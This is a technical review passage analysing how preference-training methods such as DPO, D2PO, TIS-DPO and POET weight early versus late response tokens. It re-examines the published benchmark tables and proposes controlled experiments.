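Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, try to explain why safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response. Once a model has begun a refusal, they argue, it already expects the rest, so there is little left to learn. They assume that after some position the base model gives each next token of a training response a probability above 1 − ε. At the start of training, the gradient of its predictions at those positions is then smaller than

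C√(2ε)

where C limits how strongly the parameters affect the logits. They apply this bound to supervised fine-tuning and to DPO.

The argument is sound when ε is tiny, but real text is less predictable than that. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B assigned to the tokens in 512 fixed responses to 256 prompts. The average probability rose sharply after the first positions and then leveled off. They point out that a probability of around 0.5 is already high for open-ended text and treat the measurements as support for a weaker version of their assumption.

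At ε = 0.5, the bound is C, which is effectively no restriction. A typical late token may have a smaller gradient than an opening token, but the earlier estimate of gradient dilution showed that many uncertain tokens can together contribute more to the gradient than the first differing token.

### Token weights that rise with position

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, found a trend in the opposite direction. Their method gives each token a weight according to its estimated reward. To estimate the rewards, its most successful version trains two models with DPO, one on the original pairs and one on the same pairs with the labels swapped. With π₊ for the first model and π₋ for the second, a token's weight is

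w_t = exp(μ · clamp(log [π₊(y_t | c_t) / π₋(y_t | c_t)], −0.5, 1.5))

The clamp function replaces values below −0.5 with −0.5 and values above 1.5 with 1.5. The constant μ is 1 for chosen responses and −1 for rejected ones. A chosen token gets a large weight if π₊ assigns it a much higher probability than π₋ does, and a rejected token gets a large weight if π₊ assigns it a much lower probability. The method then trains a third model using the DPO loss with these weights and a correction term that made little difference.

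The token weights in TIS-DPO seem to contain useful information. After Llama 2 7B was trained on a safety dataset, a classifier judged 96.7% of its answers safe with TIS-DPO, 74.4% with plain DPO, and 21% with random token weights.

When Liu and colleagues averaged the weights at each position, the averages tended to rise along sufficiently long responses, both chosen and rejected. Since μ has opposite signs for the two, the rise means that, later in a response, π₊ assigns increasingly higher probability than π₋ to chosen tokens and increasingly lower probability to rejected ones. The two models therefore still differ on late tokens, which would be surprising if DPO trained only the openings.

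Liu and colleagues regard the trend as a bias in their estimates. They suggest that DPO, which learns from preferences between whole responses, produces stronger signals at later positions because the model has more context there. This is plausible because, after 200 tokens of a chosen response, the context shows which kind of answer it is, and one model has learned to make that kind more likely while the other has learned to make it less likely.

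The averages have other possible causes, though. Only long responses have a token at position 300, so the late averages come from a different set of responses than the early ones. Shared openings can also lower the early averages, because neither model trains directly on those tokens and their weights should be near 1. Suppose 60% of pairs still share their text at position 5, and tokens after the divergence have an average weight of 1.5 everywhere. The average is then 1.2 at position 5 and 1.5 once all pairs have diverged. (This can explain only the first part of the rise if most pairs diverge early.)

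The clamp also hides large early differences. If the opening word of a chosen response has a log-ratio of 5 between the two models and a later word has 1.5, both get a weight of 4.5. A rejected token's weight can't exceed 1.65. The average clamped weight could therefore rise along the response even if the models differed most at the beginning.

To correct the trend, Liu and colleagues multiplied the weight at position t by 0.995^(t−1), so a token at position 100 keeps 61% of its weight and one at position 300 keeps 22%. The share of safe answers rose from 96.7% to 97.9%, and the win rate against plain DPO rose from 79.3% to 79.9%. These gains are small. Besides shifting the balance toward early tokens, the correction reduces the total weight of a 200-token response by about 37% if the weights were equal before, which acts much like a smaller β. Scaling the remaining weights back up to the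 original total would isolate the effect of position.

### Why a falling KL curve doesn't show that late tokens are untrained

The KL curve and the TIS-DPO weights measure different things, so a falling curve doesn't necessarily contradict rising weights. The curve can fall for several reasons even when late positions receive substantial training.

Later tokens are often more predictable, and the same change in the logits produces a smaller KL divergence when one token already has a high probability. Suppose training raises the logit of the most probable token by 1. If the token's probability was 0.5, it rises to 0.73 and the KL divergence is 0.111. If it was 0.98, it rises to 0.993 and the divergence is 0.005, about 21 times smaller.

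A change in the opening can also explain a change in the whole response. Suppose training raises the probability that a model opens with a list from 10% to 90%, and the original and trained models continue any given opening in the same way. The KL divergence between them is 1.76 at the opening and zero afterwards. Yet most responses are now lists, so training has changed nearly every later word the user sees. Later predictions may need no further change, as was the case after token B in the earlier tree with four responses.

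The result also depends on whose text the researchers score. Suppose that after the first 199 tokens of a rejected answer, training lowers the probability of a wrong date from 0.9 to 0.2. If only one other date is possible, the KL divergence there is 1.36, almost as large as in the list example. But if the trained model no longer writes answers that begin like this one, the curve doesn't show the change, because it is measured on the model's own text. The rising weights in TIS-DPO come from the dataset's fixed responses, which include answers like this one.

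Two studies of other training methods confirm that the curve depends on the text and task. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains reasoning models with rewards that software can verify, finds that the divergence from the base model stays high throughout responses to safety prompts and low on general prompts. *ShallowDefend* (2026) studies a model that first assesses a conversation and then writes a decision token. The divergence between its aligned and unaligned versions builds up during the assessment, peaks near the decision and then gradually vanishes, so the largest change isn't always at the start.

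### Measuring from the point of divergence

A better test would score fixed pairs and count positions from the first differing token. With j for the distance from that token, one would compute

D(j) = average of KL(π(· | c_{k+j}) ‖ π_ref(· | c_{k+j}))

separately for chosen and rejected responses. Position 0 is then the first differing token in every pair, whether it is the second word or the two-hundredth. Negative values of j cover the shared prefix, where any change must be indirect, so they provide a natural baseline.

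Three precautions would make the curve easier to interpret. Using the same responses for the average at every distance would keep short ones from dropping out. Comparing positions where the reference model was equally uncertain would remove much of the effect of predictability. Scoring new responses with both models, alongside the fixed pairs, would show how much the curve depends on the choice of text. If D(j) fell to the baseline soon after zero even on rejected responses, the claim that DPO trains mainly the first differing tokens would have much stronger support.

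The closest published measurement appears to be in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*. Its pairs come from editing rejected responses, so the differences form short spans. The paper tracks the average of −log p at each position within these spans during DPO training. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models*, which presents the same method, reports that the first token of a wrong span typically has a low probability, while later tokens have notably higher probabilities because each depends on the tokens before it.

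This measurement uses fixed text and counts positions from where the responses differ, but it records the model's probabilities, not how training changed them. If the first token of a wrong span has a probability of 0.1 and the next has 0.8 both before and after training, the curve slopes steeply even though training changed neither probability. Subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities from the trained model's would isolate the change. DPO software already computes both values for every token, so researchers could record the log-ratios by distance from k during an ordinary training run with almost no extra computation.

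## What happens when early or late tokens are given more weight

Giving early tokens more weight improved DPO in several experiments. But the methods that do this also change how far DPO moves the model and how much the length of a response matters. Once these side effects are accounted for, token position could explain a gain of at most a few points on chat benchmarks.

### A weight that shrinks along the response

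Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, introduced D2PO, which multiplies each token's log-ratio by γ^t:

L = −log σ(β Σ_t γ^t ρ⁺_t − β Σ_t γ^t ρ⁻_t)

Here t is the token's position and γ is a constant, usually just below 1. Setting γ to 1 gives DPO.

The idea of giving early tokens more weight came from two measurements on instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral NeMo 12B. Shao and colleagues measured the KL divergence between each model and its DPO-trained version, which was highest for the first tokens and fell gradually over roughly 1,400 positions. They also found that the probabilities the models gave to tokens rose along the response, to about 0.9. They concluded that early tokens bring most of the benefit of preference training and that later tokens leave little to improve. A falling KL curve can't establish this, but changing the weights and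 retraining tests it more directly.

Each model was trained on UltraFeedback prompts in two ways. The off-policy runs used the dataset's original pairs. In the on-policy runs, the model wrote five answers to each prompt, and the reward model ArmoRM picked the best as the chosen response and the worst as the rejected one. DPO and D2PO both used β = 0.1, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the results. The other baselines included IPO, KTO, SimPO and SamPO.

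D2PO beat DPO in nearly all these comparisons. In the on-policy runs, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 5.9 to 8.8 points and the Arena-Hard win rate by 3.3 to 9.7 points. Four people compared the answers of the two Gemma models on 200 questions from each benchmark. With ties counted as half a win, D2PO won 67% on AlpacaEval 2 and 69% on Arena-Hard.

### Other values of γ and other shapes

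The best rate of decay depends on the data and the benchmark. Among the values tested in the on-policy runs, γ = 0.98 gave the best length-controlled win rate and Arena-Hard score for all three models. Raw win rates were higher at 0.95. On the original UltraFeedback pairs, 0.95 gave the best Arena-Hard scores, though the answers got longer.

Shao and colleagues also tried other ways of favoring early tokens, using Gemma 2 9B and its own answers:

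| Weights | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Length-controlled | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (DPO, β = 0.1) | 47.0% | 53.4% | 56.7% |
| Exponential decay, γ^t | 57.2% | 59.7% | 66.4% |
| Opening tokens only | 48.6% | 54.7% | 57.4% |
| Linear decay to zero | 48.3% | 54.5% | 59.4% |
| Power law, 1/t^γ | 56.8% | 57.7% | 71.2% |

Training on the opening tokens alone hardly improved on DPO. This counts against the view that early tokens matter most, but the result is hard to interpret without knowing how much text the opening included. In the linear scheme, the weights reach zero at a fraction γ of the response length, and the paper doesn't report γ for these runs. If the opening-only scheme cut off at a similar fraction and γ was close to 1, it kept nearly the whole response, which would explain why its results are so close to DPO's.

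The paper's text describes the opening-only and linear schemes as worse than plain DPO, but the table shows both slightly ahead. The description would be correct if the baseline were DPO with β = 0.01, which Shao and colleagues also ran.

### What γ = 0.98 does to the loss

With γ = 0.98, the weights of a very long response add up to 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50. The first n tokens have 1 − 0.98^n of that total, so roughly the first 34 tokens have half of it and the first 114 have 90%. A token at position 200 has a weight of less than 0.02.

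A 400-token response has a total weight of 400 in DPO but 50 in D2PO, so D2PO's average weight per token is one eighth of DPO's. By this crude measure, D2PO with β = 0.1 resembles DPO with β = 0.0125. The comparison has some basis in theory, because *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) gives an approximate derivation of token-weighted DPO from an RLHF objective with a token-weighted KL penalty. Each position then has its own β, which in D2PO is βγ^t.

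By default, D2PO also counts t from the start of the prompt instead of the start of the response. The first response token therefore has a weight of 0.98^50, or 0.36, after a 50-token prompt, and 0.13 after a 100-token prompt. Shao and colleagues found that this worked much better than counting from the response, and concluded that proper scaling matters. But starting the count earlier multiplies the weights of all tokens in a response by the same number. Their relative weights stay the same, so the improvement can't come from favoring early tokens. The obvious explanation is that the effective β is smaller.

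Their appendix contains the control that this suggests, which is plain DPO with a β ten times smaller. These are the on-policy results:

| Model | Method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Length-controlled | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | DPO, β = 0.1 | 46.2% | 47.6% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | DPO, β = 0.01 | 48.3% | 49.9% | 45.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | D2PO | 47.4% | 53.5% | 47.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | DPO, β = 0.1 | 47.0% | 53.4% | 56.7% |
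| Gemma 2 9B | DPO, β = 0.01 | 54.5% | 57.1% | 65.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | D2PO | 57.2% | 59.7% | 66.4% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | DPO, β = 0.1 | 53.5% | 53.3% | 59.0% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | DPO, β = 0.01 | 58.8% | 57.3% | 63.6% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | D2PO | 57.3% | 62.1% | 62.3% |

For Gemma, lowering β without changing how positions are weighted accounts for 8.5 of the 9.7 points that D2PO gained on Arena-Hard. For Mistral, DPO with the lower β beats D2PO on two of the three measures. D2PO keeps a lead of 2.7 to 4.8 points in the length-controlled win rate, and this part of its gain is still unexplained. With the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, that lead shrinks to 1.5 points.

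### Why γ above 1 is a poor test of late tokens

When γ was above 1, so that late tokens counted more than early ones, the models did worse than with DPO. Shao and colleagues take this as evidence that early tokens are important. With γ = 1.01, preference training barely changed Gemma's win rates, which went from 37.6% to 38.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 44.1% to 43.7% on Arena-Hard. At γ = 1.02, training collapsed for Gemma and Mistral.

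The size of the weights can explain this. At γ = 1.01, the weight at position 500 is about 145, so a single token there has an effective β of 14.5. The weighted margin must reach 22 to match a preference that holds nine times out of ten, and a log-ratio of 0.15 on that one token is enough. A tiny change in the model can therefore bring the loss close to its minimum. At γ = 1.02, the weight at position 500 is about 20,000.

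So the decaying weights made β much smaller, which helped, and the growing weights made it much larger, which hurt. To test position itself, one would keep the total weight fixed and reverse the order of the weights, so that the last 34 tokens of a response had half of the total. Assigning the same weights to positions in random order would be another useful control. (The same random order would have to apply to both responses, or shared opening tokens would no longer cancel.)

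### Pairs that diverge late

For a pair with a shared prefix, D2PO's decay has a side effect. Shared tokens still cancel. Suppose that t starts at 0 with the first response token, so that the first differing token, at position k, has the weight γ^(k−1). The weighted margin is then

Δ_γ = γ^(k−1) [Σ_{j≥0} γ^j ρ⁺_{k+j} − Σ_{j≥0} γ^j ρ⁻_{k+j}]

The bracketed term is the margin we would get if decay started at the divergence point. Multiplying it by γ^(k−1) has the same effect as replacing β with βγ^(k−1). If γ = 0.98 and the responses share their first 100 tokens, this factor is about 0.13, so the pair's first gradient is about an eighth as large as that of a pair that diverges at the first token, even if the annotators were equally sure of both preferences.

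The smaller β also keeps the pair influencing the model for much longer. At β = 0.1, the bracket would have to reach about 166 for the implied preference for the chosen response to reach 90%. The weights in the bracket add up to at most 50 for each response, so the average weighted token would need a log-ratio of about 1.7 in the right direction, which is more than a fivefold change in probability. Chosen tokens that are already likely cannot increase that much. A late-diverging pair therefore starts with little influence but keeps nearly all of it, whereas an early-diverging pair has more influence at first and loses it as training proceeds.

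If every pair in a dataset diverges at about the same position, a lower learning rate or β could have much the same effect as the decay, and the optimizer would partly undo the change in gradient size. If the positions vary, the decay shifts influence from pairs that diverge late to pairs that diverge early. For example, a step-level pair from a search tree that branches after 150 tokens begins with 5% of the influence of a pair that diverges at its first word.

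Counting t from the divergence point would remove the extra factor:

w_t = γ^(t−k) for t ≥ k

The weights before k can take any value, as long as they are the same for both responses. The first differing token then has a weight of 1 in every pair, and it no longer matters how long the prompt is or whether the dataset stores the shared text as part of it. Since all the weights would be larger than in D2PO's default version, a fair trial would tune β again.

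This correction still assumes that the important tokens come soon after the divergence. In the earlier pair of history answers that open with "Sure" and "The", the wrong date at token 200 has a weight of 0.018 under either way of counting.

*GAW-PO* computes token weights from gradients. In its three worked examples, the larger weights tend to fall where a rejected response first departs from the desired behavior, rather than on the tokens that follow from the error. When the prompt forbids code blocks, the opening marker of a code block gets a large weight and the closing marker gets a smaller one. In an answer about chemistry, "acid" has a low weight where it is correct and a high weight where it is wrong. Such errors can occur anywhere in a response, and a fixed schedule such as γ^t can't adjust to their location.

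### What the theory of D2PO proves

D2PO's loss can be derived much like DPO's. If future rewards are discounted by γ per token, the implicit token reward becomes r(c, a) + γV(ca) − V(c). When these token rewards are multiplied by γ^t and summed, the soft values again cancel along the response. But the derivation assumes that annotators compare discounted totals. At γ = 0.98, they would give a mistake at token 300 about 400 times less weight than the same mistake at the start. And because t counts from the start of the prompt, they would be less certain which of the same two answers is better after a longer question.

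Shao and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how much total reward a model can lose compared with the optimal one. Let H be the length of the response, R the largest reward a token can have in absolute value, and D the average total variation distance between the two models' predictions (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability). With S for the total weight, the bound is

2R (H − S + S²D), where S = (1 − γ^H) / (1 − γ)

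As γ rises towards 1, S grows, so H − S shrinks and S²D increases. Shao and colleagues conclude that some γ between 0 and 1 must be best.

That conclusion doesn't follow. For a fixed D, the bound is lowest at S = 1/(2D). If D is smaller than 1/(2H), this value is larger than H, so the bound is lowest at γ = 1, which is plain DPO. D also depends on γ, because the trained model does.

The bound is also too loose to guide the choice of γ. Every token's reward is between −R and R, so with H = 400, two models' total rewards can never differ by more than 800R. If D = 0.01, the best S is 50, which happens to correspond to γ = 0.98, and the bound is 750R, only slightly below that maximum. At γ = 1 the bound is 3,200R, which is above it. The theorem identifies a possible trade-off, but the evidence for γ = 0.98 is entirely experimental.

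### Cutting both responses to the same length

In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose a simpler change called POET. It cuts the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one and leaves the loss as it is. If the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 200, POET removes the last 100 tokens of the chosen response.

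Proponents of emphasizing early tokens argue that DPO gives the opening of a response too little weight. A model writes from left to right, so a bad opening can spoil everything after it, and the model is also least certain about early tokens. Yet the loss gives each early token the same weight as each of the hundreds of later ones.

To check that an opening predicts the quality of the whole response, Xiao and colleagues cut the responses in 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs at various lengths, had other models complete them, and scored the results with a reward model. The score gap between chosen and rejected responses appeared early and grew more slowly as the openings got longer. They also compared completed versions of the shortened responses with the uncut ones from the same pairs. The original ranking stayed the same in 91% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

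They also prove that comparing openings of equal length leads to the same optimal model as comparing whole responses. The proof assumes that annotators judge an opening by its reward so far plus its soft value, but the labels in the data refer to finished responses. The theorem would also hold for openings of a single token, so it doesn't establish where to cut responses.

Truncation improved the length-controlled win rate of DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four settings. (DeepSeek-V3 was the judge here, so the figures aren't comparable with those of Shao and colleagues.)

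| Starting model | Length-controlled, DPO | With POET | Arena-Hard, DPO | With POET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base (7B) | 12.9% | 24.7% | 11.2% | 14.6% |
| Llama-3-Base (8B) | 16.9% | 28.4% | 18.6% | 25.5% |
| Llama-3-Instruct (8B) | 65.9% | 70.4% | 36.3% | 29.1% |
| Gemma-2-Instruct (9B) | 78.4% | 79.7% | 61.2% | 61.7% |

The gains for the base models are large, but for Llama-3-Instruct the Arena-Hard score fell by 7 points and the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell by 5. The model's answers had become 19% shorter, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that raw win rates favor long answers.

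On safety data, POET raised the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 45.2% to 82.1% for Mistral-Base and from 78.3% to 87.3% for Llama-3-Base. The POET paper attributes these gains to the position of the signal, since a refusal and a compliant answer usually differ from the first words. That is plausible, but these runs did not control for length.

### How DPO can favor and neglect the opening at once

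Shao and colleagues start from the observation that DPO changes early tokens most, while Xiao and colleagues start from the criticism that it emphasizes them too little. These claims can both be true, because the first concerns the change per token and the second concerns early tokens' share of the total change.

Suppose that training gives each of the first 50 tokens of a 400-token response a log-ratio of 0.2 and each later token a log-ratio of 0.1. Each early token has changed twice as much as a later one, but the early tokens contribute only 10 of the total log-ratio of 45, or 22%, and the later tokens contribute the other 35. A plot of KL by position would therefore peak early, even though the loss depends mostly on the later tokens.

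We can't infer from either observation how much weight the opening should have. A large change could mean that DPO already trains the opening enough, or that the opening matters so much that more training would help. A small share of the total isn't evidence that DPO trains the opening too little, because uncertain early tokens already have larger gradients. Xiao and colleagues also support their argument with the low log-probabilities of early tokens. Those are relevant to SimPO, but DPO's reward depends on log-ratios, which all start at zero.

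### Position or length?

D2PO and POET both remove much of the advantage that longer responses have in the DPO loss. POET does so by construction. In D2PO, responses of 200 and 400 tokens have total weights of 49.1 and 50.0, compared with 200 and 400 in plain DPO. An improvement from either method could therefore come from reduced length bias, even if position doesn't matter.

SamPO, which Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, makes a good control for this. It drops tokens from the longer response at random positions, so it equalizes length without favoring the opening. Xiao and colleagues compared the three methods on Mistral-Base:

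| Added to the loss | DPO, length-controlled | DPO, raw | SimPO, length-controlled | SimPO, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.9% | 10.6% | 20.0% | 18.0% |
| SamPO | 22.4% | 15.6% | 19.6% | 17.6% |
| D2PO | 15.1% | 14.8% | 12.5% | 7.9% |
| POET | 24.7% | 17.7% | 24.2% | 23.7% |

With DPO, POET raised the length-controlled win rate by 11.8 points. Keeping random positions instead of the opening raised it by 9.5 points, so the choice of the opening accounts for at most the other 2.3 points.

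Even this comparison is not fully controlled, because SamPO breaks the cancellation in the shared prefix. If the chosen response has 100 tokens and the rejected one 200, a shared opening token always counts in the chosen response but only half the time in the rejected one, so on average half of its upward push remains. POET leaves the shared opening in both responses, which preserves the cancellation, and part of the 2.3 points could come from this difference.

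The SimPO results are better evidence that position matters. SimPO already divides by length, and adding SamPO changed almost nothing, whereas adding POET gained 4.2 points. But POET's equal lengths also remove SimPO's leftover weight on shared openings, so this gain may have more than one cause too.

The effect of cutting further points mostly to length. Xiao and colleagues kept different fractions of each response and measured the length-controlled win rate of DPO:

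| Text kept | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of each original response | 14.1% | 17.2% | 16.2% | 12.9% |
| Fraction after equalizing lengths | 23.5% | 24.9% | 26.7% | 24.7% |

Equalizing the lengths raised the score by between 7.7 and 11.8 points at every fraction. Once the lengths were equal, removing the last three quarters of the text lowered the score by only 1.2 points. Removing the later text therefore made little difference in this setting. If late tokens were masking a better signal from the opening, removing them should have clearly raised the score. Keeping only the last quarter of the equalized text would test whether the opening is special or any quarter would work as well.

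*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024; not the team behind TIS-DPO) describes a gradual version of the same cut, called LD-DPO. It gives a weight α to tokens beyond the shorter response's length. LD-DPO is the same as DPO when α = 1 and would be equal-length truncation when α = 0, though the lowest value tested was 0.1. It made answers 10–40% shorter than DPO's while improving benchmark results. The paper presents LD-DPO only as a remedy for length bias, although it changes nearly the same weights as POET.

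The two comparisons of D2PO with SamPO disagree. In the on-policy runs of Shao and colleagues, D2PO beat SamPO by 4.5 to 9.1 points in length-controlled win rate. In the table by Xiao and colleagues, it trailed SamPO by 7.3 points. The choice of β may explain the disagreement. Shao and colleagues used 0.1 for both methods, which suits D2PO because its weights lower the effective β. Xiao and colleagues list 0.01 for DPO. If they kept that value for D2PO, the average token weight in a 400-token response gave an effective β of about 0.001, before any reduction for the prompt. The starting models and data also differed, so only a comparison that tunes β for each method could show which one performs better.

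### Tasks where the error comes late

Favoring early tokens is riskiest when the decisive difference is near the end. Suppose a correct solution to a math problem has 250 tokens and an incorrect one has 320, with the mistake at token 290. POET cuts the incorrect solution to its first 250 tokens, which removes the mistake, but still lowers the probability of the remaining tokens, all of which may be correct. With γ = 0.98, D2PO keeps the mistake but gives it a weight of about 0.003.

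Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that POET may not suit such tasks, and add that developers rarely use DPO and similar methods for them. The second claim is doubtful, given the work on step-level pairs and Microsoft's use of pivotal tokens in mathematics.

Giving late tokens less weight did not clearly harm mathematics scores after training on chat data. In the on-policy experiments of Shao and colleagues, Llama 3's accuracy on GSM8K was 70.5% after DPO and 72.0% after D2PO, and Gemma's was 88.5% and 88.9%. POET raised DPO's GSM8K score for two of the four models and lowered it for the other two. But these tests measure how much existing mathematical ability survives training on general prompts, not whether a model can learn from pairs of solutions when the loss gives late mistakes almost no weight.

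*Filter, Then Reweight* (2026), however, includes an example in which later tokens got more weight. The paper studies distillation, a related kind of training in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's predictions on text that the student writes. Its method gives more weight to tokens where the teacher is confident and the student is unsure. In the example, a mathematical solution, the weights increased towards the end, where the conclusions were, and were highest on words such as "Therefore" and "So". A single example from a different training method can't show how to weight tokens in DPO, but it illustrates that uncertainty needn't fade steadily over a response.

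To test directly why early tokens matter, researchers could sort pairs of solutions into groups by the position of a known first error. They would then train on each group with decaying, equal and rising token weights, keeping the total weight the same. If early tokens matter because of their position, decaying weights should help in every group. If they matter only because the quality of chat answers tends to be apparent early, decaying weights should help when the error comes early and hurt when it comes late.
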